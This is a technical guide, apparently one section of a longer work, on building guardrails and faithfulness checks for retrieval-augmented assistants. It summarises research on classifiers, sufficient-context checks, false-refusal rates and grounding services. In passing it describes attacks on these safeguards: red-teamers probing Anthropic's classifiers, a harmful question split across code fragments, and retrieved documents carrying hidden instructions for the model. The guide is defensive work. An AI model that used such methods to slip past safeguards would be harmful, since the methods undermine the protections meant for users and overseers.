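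Anthropic uses this arrangement to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its original system, which had one classifier for requests and another for replies. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it required 23.7% more computation.

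*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. It first checks each exchange with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the answering model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries, while using 3.5% as much computing power as the earlier system.

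That 0.05% includes correct refusals, so at most one in 2,000 queries was falsely refused. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the figure with the earlier system's 0.38%, but their comparison table puts the earlier system at 0.073%. The saving in computing power is therefore more impressive than the fall in refusals. The policy is also narrow, which matters for anyone designing a broader guardrail. Few people ask questions that resemble a request for help making nerve gas, but students often ask questions that resemble "Which course should I take?"

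The system resisted attacks well despite its low refusal rate. In about 198,000 attempts, hired attackers found one serious weakness, and none of them found a method that got detailed answers to all eight of the test's target questions. The system works partly because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining them stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers.

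Most builders can't copy the probe because companies that sell access to a model don't normally expose its internal activity. These builders can instead use a small classifier as the first check. An earlier version of Anthropic's system did this with two separate classifiers, sent about 10% of traffic to the second, and used 28% as much computing power as the original.

In any such sequence, the second model checks only the requests that the first one flags. The first check therefore needs a low threshold, so that it flags nearly all harmful requests, along with many harmless ones. Blocking a request on the first check alone makes sense only for rules that almost never flag harmless requests.

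### Give the guardrail the user's request, without the documents

Some assistants combine the retrieved documents and the question into a single prompt and send all of it to the guardrail. This is convenient because the program has to build that prompt anyway, but it makes the guardrail less reliable.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails on 6,795 harmful queries. They were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, plus gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two general models from OpenAI that were given Llama Guard's instructions so they would act as guardrails. Each guardrail judged every query twice, first alone and then with the five Wikipedia passages that best matched the query's wording. The passages don't change what the user is asking for, so a sound guardrail should give the same verdict both times.

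On average, the verdict changed for 10.9% of queries, and 72% of those changes went from right to wrong. The share of harmful queries that the guardrails missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 3% to 24% across guardrails. Llama Guard 4, the newest of its family in the test, did worst. About 90% of the changes in its verdicts were for the worse, which, at a 24% change rate, implies that its misses rose by about 19 percentage points.

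She and her colleagues then varied the documents. A single passage caused most of the changes, and going from one to ten added few more. Passages chosen at random caused fewer changes than relevant ones in Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models, but more in Llama Guard 4. A different search method reduced the number of changes but didn't eliminate them. Builders therefore can't fix the problem by retrieving fewer or better passages.

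She et al. also tested 1,569 safe queries from XSTest and the harder part of OR-Bench, and adding documents changed about 14% of verdicts. Here, by contrast, most of the changes were corrections, in which a guardrail that had wrongly flagged a query now passed it, and only a third were for the worse.

Harmless text seems to push verdicts towards "safe", which would explain both results. Guardrails then miss more harmful queries but wrongly block fewer safe ones. She and colleagues suggest that guardrails may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the material becomes complicated. The benefit on safe queries is probably larger in these tests than it would be on ordinary requests, because the test sets consist of questions that guardrails tend to block by mistake. Adding irrelevant text is a poor way to reduce false refusals, since it also lets harmful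 requests through. Moving the threshold gives the builder much more control.

Neither longer reasoning nor new instructions helped much. When gpt-oss-120B reasoned at greater length, the share of requests on which it changed its verdict fell by only about half a percentage point. The smaller gpt-oss-20B ran out of room while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. She et al. also instructed each guardrail to ignore retrieved documents. This reduced the changes for three of the five guardrails, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes went from right to wrong.

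It is better to send the user's request to the guardrail before the search. This requires nothing extra and keeps harmless passages from influencing the verdict. The guardrail does need the user's earlier messages, because "And how much of the second one?" is unclear by itself. It should receive those messages as the user wrote them, without the passages the assistant retrieved.

A check that sees only the request can miss a harmful question. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a question split into fragments across a piece of computer code, where nothing looks harmful until the answering model puts the fragments together. When they replaced the separate checks on requests and replies with one classifier that follows the whole exchange, serious weaknesses fell from 13 in 695,000 attack attempts to 2 in 226,000. The counts are small, but they are some evidence that a check for harm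 should also cover the draft answer and compare it with the request.

Retrieved documents can skew that later check too. She and colleagues had the five guardrails judge 54,179 replies from eight models, with and without the documents the models had used. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases. They read 150 of the changed verdicts and judged that 64% had gone from right to wrong. A guardrail that is stable on requests may also be unstable on replies. Of the five, gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable on requests and the least stable on replies. An assistant therefore works better with two separate checks after generation: a harm check that uses only the request and the draft, and a faithfulness gate that compares the draft with the documents.

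### Screen the retrieved documents separately

Some requests look harmless because the danger is in the documents. An input guardrail that checks only the request would allow "Summarise the second document" even if that document explains how to make a weapon. A document may also contain hidden instructions for the model. Catching either problem requires checking the documents themselves.

Huang and colleagues include such a check in their research assistant. A language model decides whether the web address or content of each source the search returns is malicious, and scores the source from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, authority and timeliness. A malicious source gets the lowest score and a warning label. The system then passes every source, including the malicious ones, to the model that writes the report and relies on that model to take the labels into account, which is less safe than removing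 the malicious sources.

The source check detected only 11% to 35% of harmful sources across five language models and two ways of counting. Adding it to a system that already checked the request and the research plan raised the rate of successful defence only from 48.4% to 50.1%. Checking the request had helped far more, raising that rate from 32.4% to 45.1%. It also cut wrongful refusals from 13.7% to 6.4%, which is surprising for an added safeguard. This may be because the request check rewrites mildly problematic requests, so the next model has less reason to refuse them.

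Huang and colleagues had to judge unfamiliar web pages while the user waited. Screening is easier for an assistant with a fixed collection, because the builder can check each document once, when adding it. No user is waiting, so a slow model can read the whole document and a person can review anything doubtful. The builder can then remove the document or restrict who can retrieve it. If a document changes, the builder needs to check it again.

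## Check whether the retrieved documents can support an answer

Once a request passes the input guardrail, the search returns the closest passages, even if none of them is useful. Checking the passages before generation avoids drafting an answer that the system would have to withhold.

### A minimum similarity score

The check that needs the least computation compares embeddings. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers engineers' questions about three European railway specifications. It usually retrieves three passages and averages their similarity to the question. If the average is below 0.3, the engineer gets a default message instead of an answer. A second check compares the draft answer with the same passages and requires an average similarity of at least 0.5.

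Averaging can cause false refusals. Suppose the three passages score 0.65, 0.10 and 0.10. Their average is 0.28, which is below the 0.3 cut-off, so the assistant would refuse even though the first passage might contain the whole answer. The Carolina Guide's rule avoids this problem because it needs only one passage above its cut-off of 0.15. That cut-off isn't necessarily more lenient than 0.3, though, because different embedding models produce different ranges of scores. A builder who changes the embedding model has to choose the cut-off again.

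Russo and colleagues chose their cut-offs by testing but don't report how often the checks were wrong. In the first round of trials, testers saw the default message when it wasn't needed. This improved in the second round, after the team added keyword matching to the search and rewrote the model's instructions. Some of the false refusals may therefore have come from poor search results, which changing the cut-offs can't fix.

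### On topic without the answer

A similarity score shows whether a passage is about the same subject as the question. In *Structural Limits of Guardrail Optimization in Resource-Constrained RAG*, Mohammadian and Nemati tested how much this score helps, using an assistant that answers from the seven Harry Potter novels. They asked it 100 questions from a set about the books, 50 general-knowledge questions, and 25 questions that the books can't answer, on topics such as the films and their actors. They then loosened the similarity cut-off in steps.

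| Cut-off | Book questions let through | Other questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 38% | 94.7% |
| Second | 55% | 90.7% |
| Third | 67% | 78.7% |
| Loosest | 82% | 65.3% |

The strictest setting blocked 62 of the 100 book questions. The loosest still blocked 86% of the general-knowledge questions. But it blocked only 24% of the film questions and 18% of the book questions, so it barely separated those two groups.

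This evidence has two weaknesses. With only 25 film questions, each one changes the result by four percentage points. More seriously, an earlier version of the system let through 96% of the book questions while blocking 84% of the film questions and all the general-knowledge ones. Mohammadian and Nemati couldn't explain why the results differed and suspect that somebody rebuilt the document database without recording the change. If the earlier result was real, a similarity cut-off can sometimes work well, but a builder would still need to test it before relying on it.

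Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, found a similar pattern with an even simpler measure, the share of the question's words that appear in the passage. They scored the measure by how often it ranked a question the passage answers above one it doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but only 0.573 when people had written them about that passage. Simple measures can screen out questions on the wrong subject, but checking whether the passages contain the answer requires reading them.

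### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this stricter test. The context is sufficient if and only if some answer would be plausible given the information in the retrieved text. A plausible answer has to be the right kind of thing, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born. The context is insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

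One of their examples is the question "What country does Ali live in?" The retrieved text says that Ali lives in Paris, which is insufficient context because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, because nobody can take a train from Texas to France. The text never names the country, but a reader can infer it from the two facts.

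A live system can apply this definition because it doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance. For the same reason, sufficient context can be wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and placed the passage among four others that contained no answer. Telling small models to abstain did not work reliably in this case, although *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) notes that it worked well when the evidence was missing. A sufficiency check would probably let the altered passage through because it contains a plausible answer, so the remedy is to keep errors out of the collection.

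Joren and colleagues automated the check with a language model. They prompted the model to list the smaller questions the answer depends on, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, and then answer each one from the text before giving a verdict. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases with one worked example in the prompt, and on 87% without it. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 93% result runs from about 87% to 96%.

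Newer models don't necessarily do as well on other data. Chen and colleagues gave the same prompt to GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model, on six datasets that pair sufficient evidence with closely matched insufficient evidence. They made some of the insufficient cases by replacing a necessary passage with a related one. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.784, which for a yes-or-no rater is the average of the share of sufficient cases it accepts and the share of insufficient cases it rejects. The score is therefore roughly comparable to the earlier 93%, and it suggests that a builder should measure the rater on the assistant's own questions.

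Writing out the reasoning also takes time. On a small local model, the prompt took a median of 5.6 seconds and did barely better than chance. Chen and colleagues built a faster scorer, RINSE, from three small components. The first checks whether each part of the question has a match in some passage. The second looks for a piece of text that could be the answer, and the third reads the top five passages together, in case the answer depends on several of them. RINSE scored 0.837 and took a median of 36.5 milliseconds.

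RINSE had a modest practical effect. Chen and colleagues placed it in front of 12 open models. On average, the models then answered 51.1% of questions with insufficient evidence, down from 63.6%, but they also answered fewer questions with sufficient evidence, 78.3% instead of 86.1%. At these rates, if the search finds sufficient evidence for more than about 62% of questions, the check blocks more answers with sufficient evidence than without it. A builder could choose a more lenient threshold, but it would stop fewer unsupported answers.

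### Correct answers from insufficient context

The simplest policy, refusing whenever the context is insufficient, would discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the rater judged the context insufficient.

The models probably learned most of these answers in training. In other cases, the passages supplied one missing fact and the model had learned the rest. Some answers may have been lucky guesses, since guesses on yes-or-no questions are right about half the time. The rater also made some mistakes, so a few of the contexts may have been sufficient.

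The share of correct answers was much lower, at 8–23%, on the 115 hand-labelled cases, which Joren and colleagues chose because they were hard and depended on the context. A university's petition rules may resemble these cases more than general trivia, because the model is less likely to have learned the rules in training.

The harm from blocking also depends on what the assistant is for. If a strict faithfulness gate would stop a correct but unsupported answer anyway, blocking it earlier does little extra harm. Blocking does much more harm if users mainly want correct answers to general questions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model answered 83.7% of questions about well-known subjects correctly without documents. When told to answer only from the context and given three off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

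Joren and colleagues instead combine sufficiency with the model's confidence. A smaller model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient, and the answering model estimates the probability that its answer is correct. A logistic regression, a simple formula trained on labelled examples, uses both signals to predict how likely the answer is to be wrong. The system withholds the answer if that likelihood exceeds a chosen threshold. It can therefore give a high-confidence answer despite insufficient context, or withhold a low-confidence answer even when the context is sufficient.

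Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models answered, the combination raised the share answered correctly by 2–10%. The gains were largest on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Gemma did not improve on MuSiQue, a harder set, where the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight. A practical drawback is that the model has to produce an answer before it can rate its confidence, so only the sufficiency label is available before generation.

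Confidence may be less useful for private documents. One of Chen and colleagues' datasets consists of invented news stories, which no model could have learned about in training. On that dataset, four methods that relied on a generated answer scored 0.503 to 0.520, close to chance, while RINSE scored 0.773. The answers came from a small model, so a stronger model's confidence might be more reliable. The system in *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) also uses two signals and abstains only when neither the model's own knowledge nor the retrieved context seems reliable.

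### Can the answering model make the decision?

A builder could skip the separate check and tell the answering model to refuse when the documents don't contain the answer. Chen and colleagues tried this with 12 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. Some also refused many questions that had enough evidence, and a very small Qwen model refused the most, at 29.7%.

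These results differ from those of the model that declined all 147 times, which was given off-topic passages. Chen and colleagues' insufficient passages were often on the right subject and named the right people and places, which makes the missing information harder to notice. Differences between the models may also have contributed to the different results.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested over 30 models on a wider range of problems. They started with questions that strong models could answer, then used language models to alter the question or its documents in 176 ways, each introducing one of six kinds of flaw. *RefusalBench* counts a refusal as the correct response when the flaw is serious, but in practice another response may help the user more. The last column lists a suggested response for each flaw.

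| Flaw | Example | More useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean an animal or sports equipment | Ask which one the user means |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | Look for a more authoritative source, or report both figures |
| Missing information | The text never names the chief executive | Search again |
| False premise | The question is about a "Mars division" that doesn't exist | Correct the premise |
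| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the text gives two people's salaries | Give the salaries and explain that they aren't an average |
| Opinion or prediction | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the text gives only their sizes | Give the sizes and leave the judgement to the user |

A model should still answer when the alteration is mild, but refuse when it is moderate or severe. With one document, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy, at 73.0%. With several documents, its accuracy was 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 47.4%.

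These figures understate how often the models refused, because a refusal counted as correct only if the model also identified the right flaw. With one document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it identified the right flaw 54.1% of the time. It also refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those questions all had mild flaws, so it would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary questions.

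In the single-document test, models that missed fewer refusals tended to make more false refusals, with a correlation of −0.78. GPT-4o was an extreme case of this pattern. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Models also tended to label other flaws as missing information. A live assistant that used this label to decide what to do next might keep searching when it should ask the user what "bat" meant.

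All the models in RefusalBench date from 2025 or earlier, but *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports results for some newer ones on a different test. With one search per question, GPT-5 mini correctly declined 70.3% of unanswerable questions and attempted 97.6% of answerable ones. Gemini 3 Flash declined 71.3% and attempted 95.1%. Both struck a much better balance than GPT-4o, though the two tests aren't directly comparable.

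False refusals still vary widely between models. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models declined to answer despite having enough information. The average rate was 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6.5% for GPT-5 and 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. A builder who chose Claude Sonnet 4 because it had the top single-document score on RefusalBench might therefore have disappointed many users. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

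### What to do when the evidence is thin

When the check finds too little evidence, the assistant can search again, ask the user a question, answer in part, or refuse.

Searching again works best if the check identifies what is missing. In *S2G-RAG* (2026), a model decides whether the context is sufficient and, if it isn't, lists the missing facts. *MARA* (2026) adds a middle verdict, "partially sufficient", and writes feedback to guide the next search. In *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026), the system breaks the question into requirements and searches for evidence on whichever one is still unmet. For example, if a student asks about double-counting a course and the passages give only the general rule, the next search can look for exceptions in that student's degree.

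Searching more takes longer and can also make an assistant worse at declining unanswerable questions. When GPT-5 mini could search repeatedly in *DeclineCraft*, its answer accuracy rose from 73.9% to 76.9%, but its rate of correctly declining unanswerable questions fell from 70.3% to 52.7%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of correct declines fell less, from 71.3% to 66.7%, but its accuracy barely improved. This may be because each search adds more on-topic text, which makes an answer seem better supported than it is. The builder should therefore limit the number of searches and repeat the sufficiency check after each one.

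Asking the user helps when the user knows the missing fact. If the documents give different rules for the Columbia and Aiken campuses, the assistant can ask which one the student attends. But models may be poor at explaining what they need. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that larger models don't automatically give useful clarification after a refusal, and trained a small model to provide it. For common gaps, such as campus or degree, the builder can write the questions in advance.

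A partial answer is often better than none. If a student asks for both the fee and the deadline for dropping a course, and the documents contain only the fee, the assistant can give the fee and say that it couldn't find the deadline. The check needs to assess each part of the question separately, because a single verdict of "insufficient" would withhold the fee too. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* tests models on questions like these and points out that earlier tests score only one answer per question.

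Documents can also narrow down an answer without settling it. *CLADE* (2026) examines how retrieved text that gives only the answer's broader category leads models to guess instead of abstaining. If a handbook says that a course meets "a science requirement" but doesn't say which one, the assistant should report that and not choose a requirement for the student.

The assistant should refuse when further searching finds nothing, the user can't supply the missing fact, and no useful part of the answer has support. Refusing can also be right when the available part of the answer would mislead without the rest. For instance, a passage may give the normal dose of a medicine but leave out the limit for people with kidney disease. If the user has mentioned that condition, the assistant should withhold the dose and refer the user to a pharmacist.

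## Check the draft answer against its sources

Even with the right passages, the model can misread one, leave out a condition, or add something from its training data. A faithfulness gate checks for these errors before the user sees the draft. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) treats this check as a tracing problem, in which each claim should be traceable to a place in the retrieved text.

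### One answer with four claims

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant how refunds work. The search returns three passages from the shop's policy:

- "Customers may return unused items within 30 days of delivery for a full refund, except clearance items, which are final sale."
- "We send refunds to the original payment method within five working days of receiving the item."
- "Customers pay for return postage unless the item is faulty."

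The model drafts this answer: "You can return any unused item within 30 days of delivery for a full refund. We'll send the money to your original payment method. It should take no more than five working days after we receive the item. You'll need to pay for return postage unless the item is faulty."

The first sentence leaves out the exception for clearance items. A customer who relied on it could send back a clearance jacket, pay the postage, and get no refund.

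The gate first splits the draft into claims that make sense on their own. Here each sentence is one claim, but "It should take no more than five working days" has to become "The refund should take no more than five working days". Conditions have to stay attached to their claims. If the splitter cut "unless the item is faulty" from the last sentence, the gate would reject a claim that isn't in the draft. A language model usually does the splitting, which adds a model call to every answer.

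Next, the gate should find all the passages that bear on each claim, not just the closest match. If the policy listed the clearance exception in a separate passage, the passage closest to the first claim would contain only the general rule, and the claim would look fully supported. When the assistant retrieves only a few passages, checking each claim against all of them is simplest. The gate still can't detect an exception that the search failed to retrieve.

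The gate then checks whether the passages support the claim, contradict it, or don't address it. A claim that the passages don't address has to count as unsupported. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows the problem with penalising only claims that contradict the passages, as its testing tool, DeepEval, does. Answers written from retrieved passages scored 0.893 to 0.902 for faithfulness, but answers written without passages scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict.

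### Judge the answer by its weakest claim

Many checkers give each claim a support score from 0 to 1. The refund answer might get these scores:

| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| The customer can return any unused item within 30 days | 0.30 |
| The refund goes to the original payment method | 0.98 |
| The refund takes no more than five working days | 0.97 |
| The customer pays for postage unless the item is faulty | 0.95 |

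The average is 0.80, so a gate that requires an average of at least 0.75 would release the answer. A gate that requires every claim to score at least 0.75 would withhold it, because the first claim scores only 0.30. Counting the share of supported claims has the same weakness as averaging, because three of the four claims are supported and a 75% threshold would release the answer.

The problem gets worse as answers get longer. If the draft had six more claims that each scored 0.97, the average would rise to 0.90, and the first claim would be just as misleading. Averages are useful for comparing two versions of an assistant over many questions, but a gate acts on one answer at a time.

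Judging an answer by its weakest claim makes false alarms more likely as the number of claims grows. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one claim in 19% of sound four-claim answers and in 40% of sound ten-claim answers. A gate that withheld all of those answers would refuse many users needlessly.

A builder can reduce this harm by repairing the rejected claim and keeping the rest of the answer. The gate can also apply a stricter threshold to claims about money, dates and eligibility than to background information. The builder needs a calibration set to choose those thresholds.

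### Methods for judging a claim

The simplest method compares the embeddings of the claim and the passage. The railway assistant checks its draft answers this way. The method can catch an off-topic answer, but adding or removing "not" may barely change the score. "Clearance items can be returned" and "Clearance items cannot be returned", for example, are about the same thing and share almost all their words. The refund answer, which leaves out an exception, would probably pass too.

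An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, so it can take account of a word like "not". Early checkers compared single sentences, which works badly when the support for a claim is spread across several. For instance, the claim "You can return a faulty jacket free of charge and have your money within five working days of its arrival" depends on two of the shop's passages.

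Small trained checkers address this weakness. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to generate training examples with realistic factual errors, so that the checker would learn to verify each fact in a claim and combine information from several sentences. Its best version, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled test sets, at a 400th of the cost. GPT-4 is now old, so a small checker may no longer match the best judges.

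Other small checkers include HHEM, from the search company Vectara, and LettuceDetect, which labels individual words and so identifies what a repair step should change. IBM's Granite Guardian, which some builders already use to screen requests, can also check whether an answer follows from the retrieved documents.

A large language model can act as the judge if the prompt gives it the passages and the claims. It can also follow specific instructions, such as "reject any claim that omits an exception." It usually takes longer than a small checker and costs more per answer.

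Some newer detectors use the internal activity of a language model. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one that avoids the large labelled training sets many checkers need and the expense of an outside judge. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which gives a small model a map of how parts of the answer depended on one another and on the input, and has a threshold that controls how many correct answers pass. Both papers report better results than earlier detectors, but their methods, like Anthropic's probe, need access to a model's internals, which most builders lack.

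### How accurate the checkers are

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on four human-labelled sets of summaries. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries a checker accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it catches, so guessing scores 50%. Several of the researchers work at Vectara, which makes HHEM.

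The table shows the average over all four sets when the checker judged separate claims and when it judged the whole summary. The last two columns give whole-summary results on two of the sets, RAGTruth and FaithBench.

| Checker | Separate claims | Whole summary | RAGTruth | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large (355 million parameters) | 65.2% | 58.3% | 52.8% | 50.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million) | 67.1% | 65.8% | 64.4% | 52.6% |
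| MiniCheck-RoBERTa-L (355 million) | 68.8% | 62.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion) | 71.2% | 73.5% | 79.4% | 55.7% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 72.1% | 76.2% | 83.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 77.4% | 85.1% | 62.5% |

Splitting summaries into claims helped the smaller checkers but not the larger ones. For GPT-4o and o3-mini, the prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. A builder with a strong checker may therefore get a better overall verdict by giving it the whole answer. Checking claims separately is still useful for repairing an answer, because it shows which claims need fixing.

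A balanced accuracy of 77% is too low for a gate that withholds every answer the checker rejects. If the checker were equally accurate on faithful and unfaithful answers, it would reject 23% of the faithful ones.

These results may not reflect how well a checker would do on a live assistant. All four sets consist of summaries, and one uses summaries from models older than ChatGPT. *FaithBench* (2024) contains only difficult cases, chosen because detectors often disagreed about them, so it understates accuracy on ordinary text. HHEM was one of those detectors, which puts it at a further disadvantage in the whole-summary test.

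The human labels contain mistakes too. RAGTruth has about 18,000 responses with word-by-word labels, covering question answering, news summaries and descriptions of data, according to *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* notes that RAGTruth's annotators missed many unsupported passages, so a checker can be marked wrong for correctly flagging one. For a later project, RAGTruth++, two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the responses and found more errors.

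Showing a judge examples of past mistakes can make it more accurate. Tamber and colleagues gave their judge nine other summaries of the same article, with human labels showing what was wrong with each. With o3-mini as the judge, accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best result without examples. The judge still missed 74 of 396 unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones.

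This method suits questions that come up often. For example, the shop could have staff label a few past answers about refunds and put them in the judge's prompt. The method wouldn't help with a question nobody had asked before.

Newer models have superseded all the judges in the table, but they still disagree with one another. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the same 220 answers for faithfulness. When each score counted as a pass or a fail, the two judges agreed 78.2% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35. Replacing one judge with the other would change the gate's decision on more than one answer in five, though these figures don't show which judge was right.

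### Ready-made checks from Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, includes a "contextual grounding check". According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, it gives each answer one score for grounding in the source and another for relevance to the question. The builder sets a minimum for each, from 0 to 0.99. The service can block answers that score below a minimum, or only report them so the builder can test a threshold before it affects users.

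The relevance score catches answers that are faithful to the source but don't address the question. If the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan, a check for faithfulness alone would release "The capital of UK is London" because the source supports it.

Another of Amazon's examples resembles the refund answer. A bank's documents list a charge of 23.99% for late credit card payments, and the answer gives 23.99% as the card's transaction charge. The number is in the source, but it belongs to a different charge, so the answer is ungrounded.

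The check has two versions, Classic and Standard. Classic, the default, lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. Standard handles inferences and phrasing of this kind better, and gives more consistent scores to answers that mean the same thing. The two versions can score the same answer differently, so a builder who switches has to test the thresholds again. If a builder updates a check that uses Standard and leaves out the version setting, the check returns to Classic.

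Amazon limits the source to 100,000 characters, the question to 1,000 and the answer to 5,000. It doesn't explain in its guide how much one bad claim lowers the score of an otherwise sound answer. A builder should test answers like the one about refunds, and could check each claim separately if the overall score stays high despite the error.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a similar service in Azure AI Content Safety. Its fast mode labels text as grounded or ungrounded, and its slower reasoning mode explains what it flagged. The builder can specify whether the text is medical or general, and whether it is a summary or an answer to a question. The service works best in English. In 2024, Microsoft limited the sources to 55,000 characters per call.

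According to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, Azure's output also includes the proportion of the text that is ungrounded. Like an average, this proportion can hide a single faulty sentence. The faulty sentence makes up about 29% of the refund answer, so a rule that allowed up to a third of the text to be ungrounded would release the answer. The yes-or-no verdict is safer for a gate. Neither company's guide gives error rates, so builders have to measure them on their own answers.

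### Repair or withhold

When the gate finds an unsupported claim, it can delete the claim, have the model write the answer again, or withhold the whole answer.

Deletion is quick and works well for extra details. If the model had added that most refunds arrive the next day, the gate could remove that sentence without harming the rest. Deleting the first sentence of the refund answer would be a mistake, because the customer would learn how the shop pays refunds but not which items qualify. After any deletion, the gate needs to check that the remaining text still answers the question and doesn't mislead.

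Regeneration is better when the passages contain the correct information. The gate can send the model the rejected claim and the passage it misstates, and tell it to correct the claim. The first sentence might become "You can return unused items within 30 days of delivery, except clearance items." The gate has to check the new draft too, since it may contain a new error. One or two attempts are usually a sensible limit, because each adds the time to write and check another answer.

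Azure can make the correction itself, using a feature that Microsoft still labels a preview. In one example from Microsoft's guide, the service changes a patient's name from Kevin to Jane to match the source.

In another example from the guide, a user asks for the current interest rate and the draft gives 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", so the service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected answer leaves out the date and so presents a July 2024 figure as current, much as the refund answer leaves out the clearance exception. Microsoft itself cautions that the feature makes answers more reliable but doesn't guarantee that they are right, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*.

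Withholding an answer makes sense when its central claim is still unsupported after a second attempt, or when a partial answer could do harm. If only a side detail is unsupported, withholding the whole answer is a false refusal.

### Mistakes that a gate can miss or cause

The gate passes any claim that accurately repeats a false or outdated source. Automatic correction can even make a correct answer wrong. If the model gives the shop's new return period of 45 days but the collection still holds the old 30-day policy, the gate will change the answer to 30 days. Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date.

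If the collection contains both the old and new policies, one document would support a claim from the old policy and the other would contradict it. AWS evaluates all the sources it receives together, and its guide doesn't explain what happens when they conflict. The builder should remove replaced documents from the search rather than rely on the gate to resolve the conflict.

A gate can also reject a correct inference. Suppose a customer writes that an item arrived on 3 March, and the assistant replies that the last day to return it is 2 April. That date follows from the 30-day rule, but it isn't in any document. A strict checker may mark it as unsupported, particularly if it doesn't receive the customer's message. The builder can give the checker that message, have ordinary software calculate dates and totals, and tell the model to show its working.

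Even the strongest judge in Tamber and colleagues' study was inconsistent about claims that aren't in the source. FaithBench labels information "benign" if it is missing from the source but supported by general knowledge. Given nine labelled examples, the judge flagged 34 of 84 benign summaries. Whether to release such claims is a policy choice, and the judge's instructions should state the policy. A travel assistant can safely add that Paris is in France, while a pharmacy's assistant probably shouldn't add anything about doses.

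Citations don't solve these problems by themselves. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model actually relied on that document when writing the statement. A model can also write from memory and then attach a document that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalisation. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense.

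A gate that compares claims with documents can't detect post-rationalisation, because the document supports the claim. That may do no harm until the shop changes its policy. The gate should then catch an outdated answer from memory, while an assistant that only requires a citation would probably let it through. A builder can test for post-rationalisation in advance by changing a number in a test copy of a document and checking whether the answer changes.

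The judge may also make the same mistakes as the generator. A model that overlooks the clearance exception while writing the answer may overlook it again while checking. Using a judge from a different developer should reduce this risk, although models with similar training data can still make similar errors.

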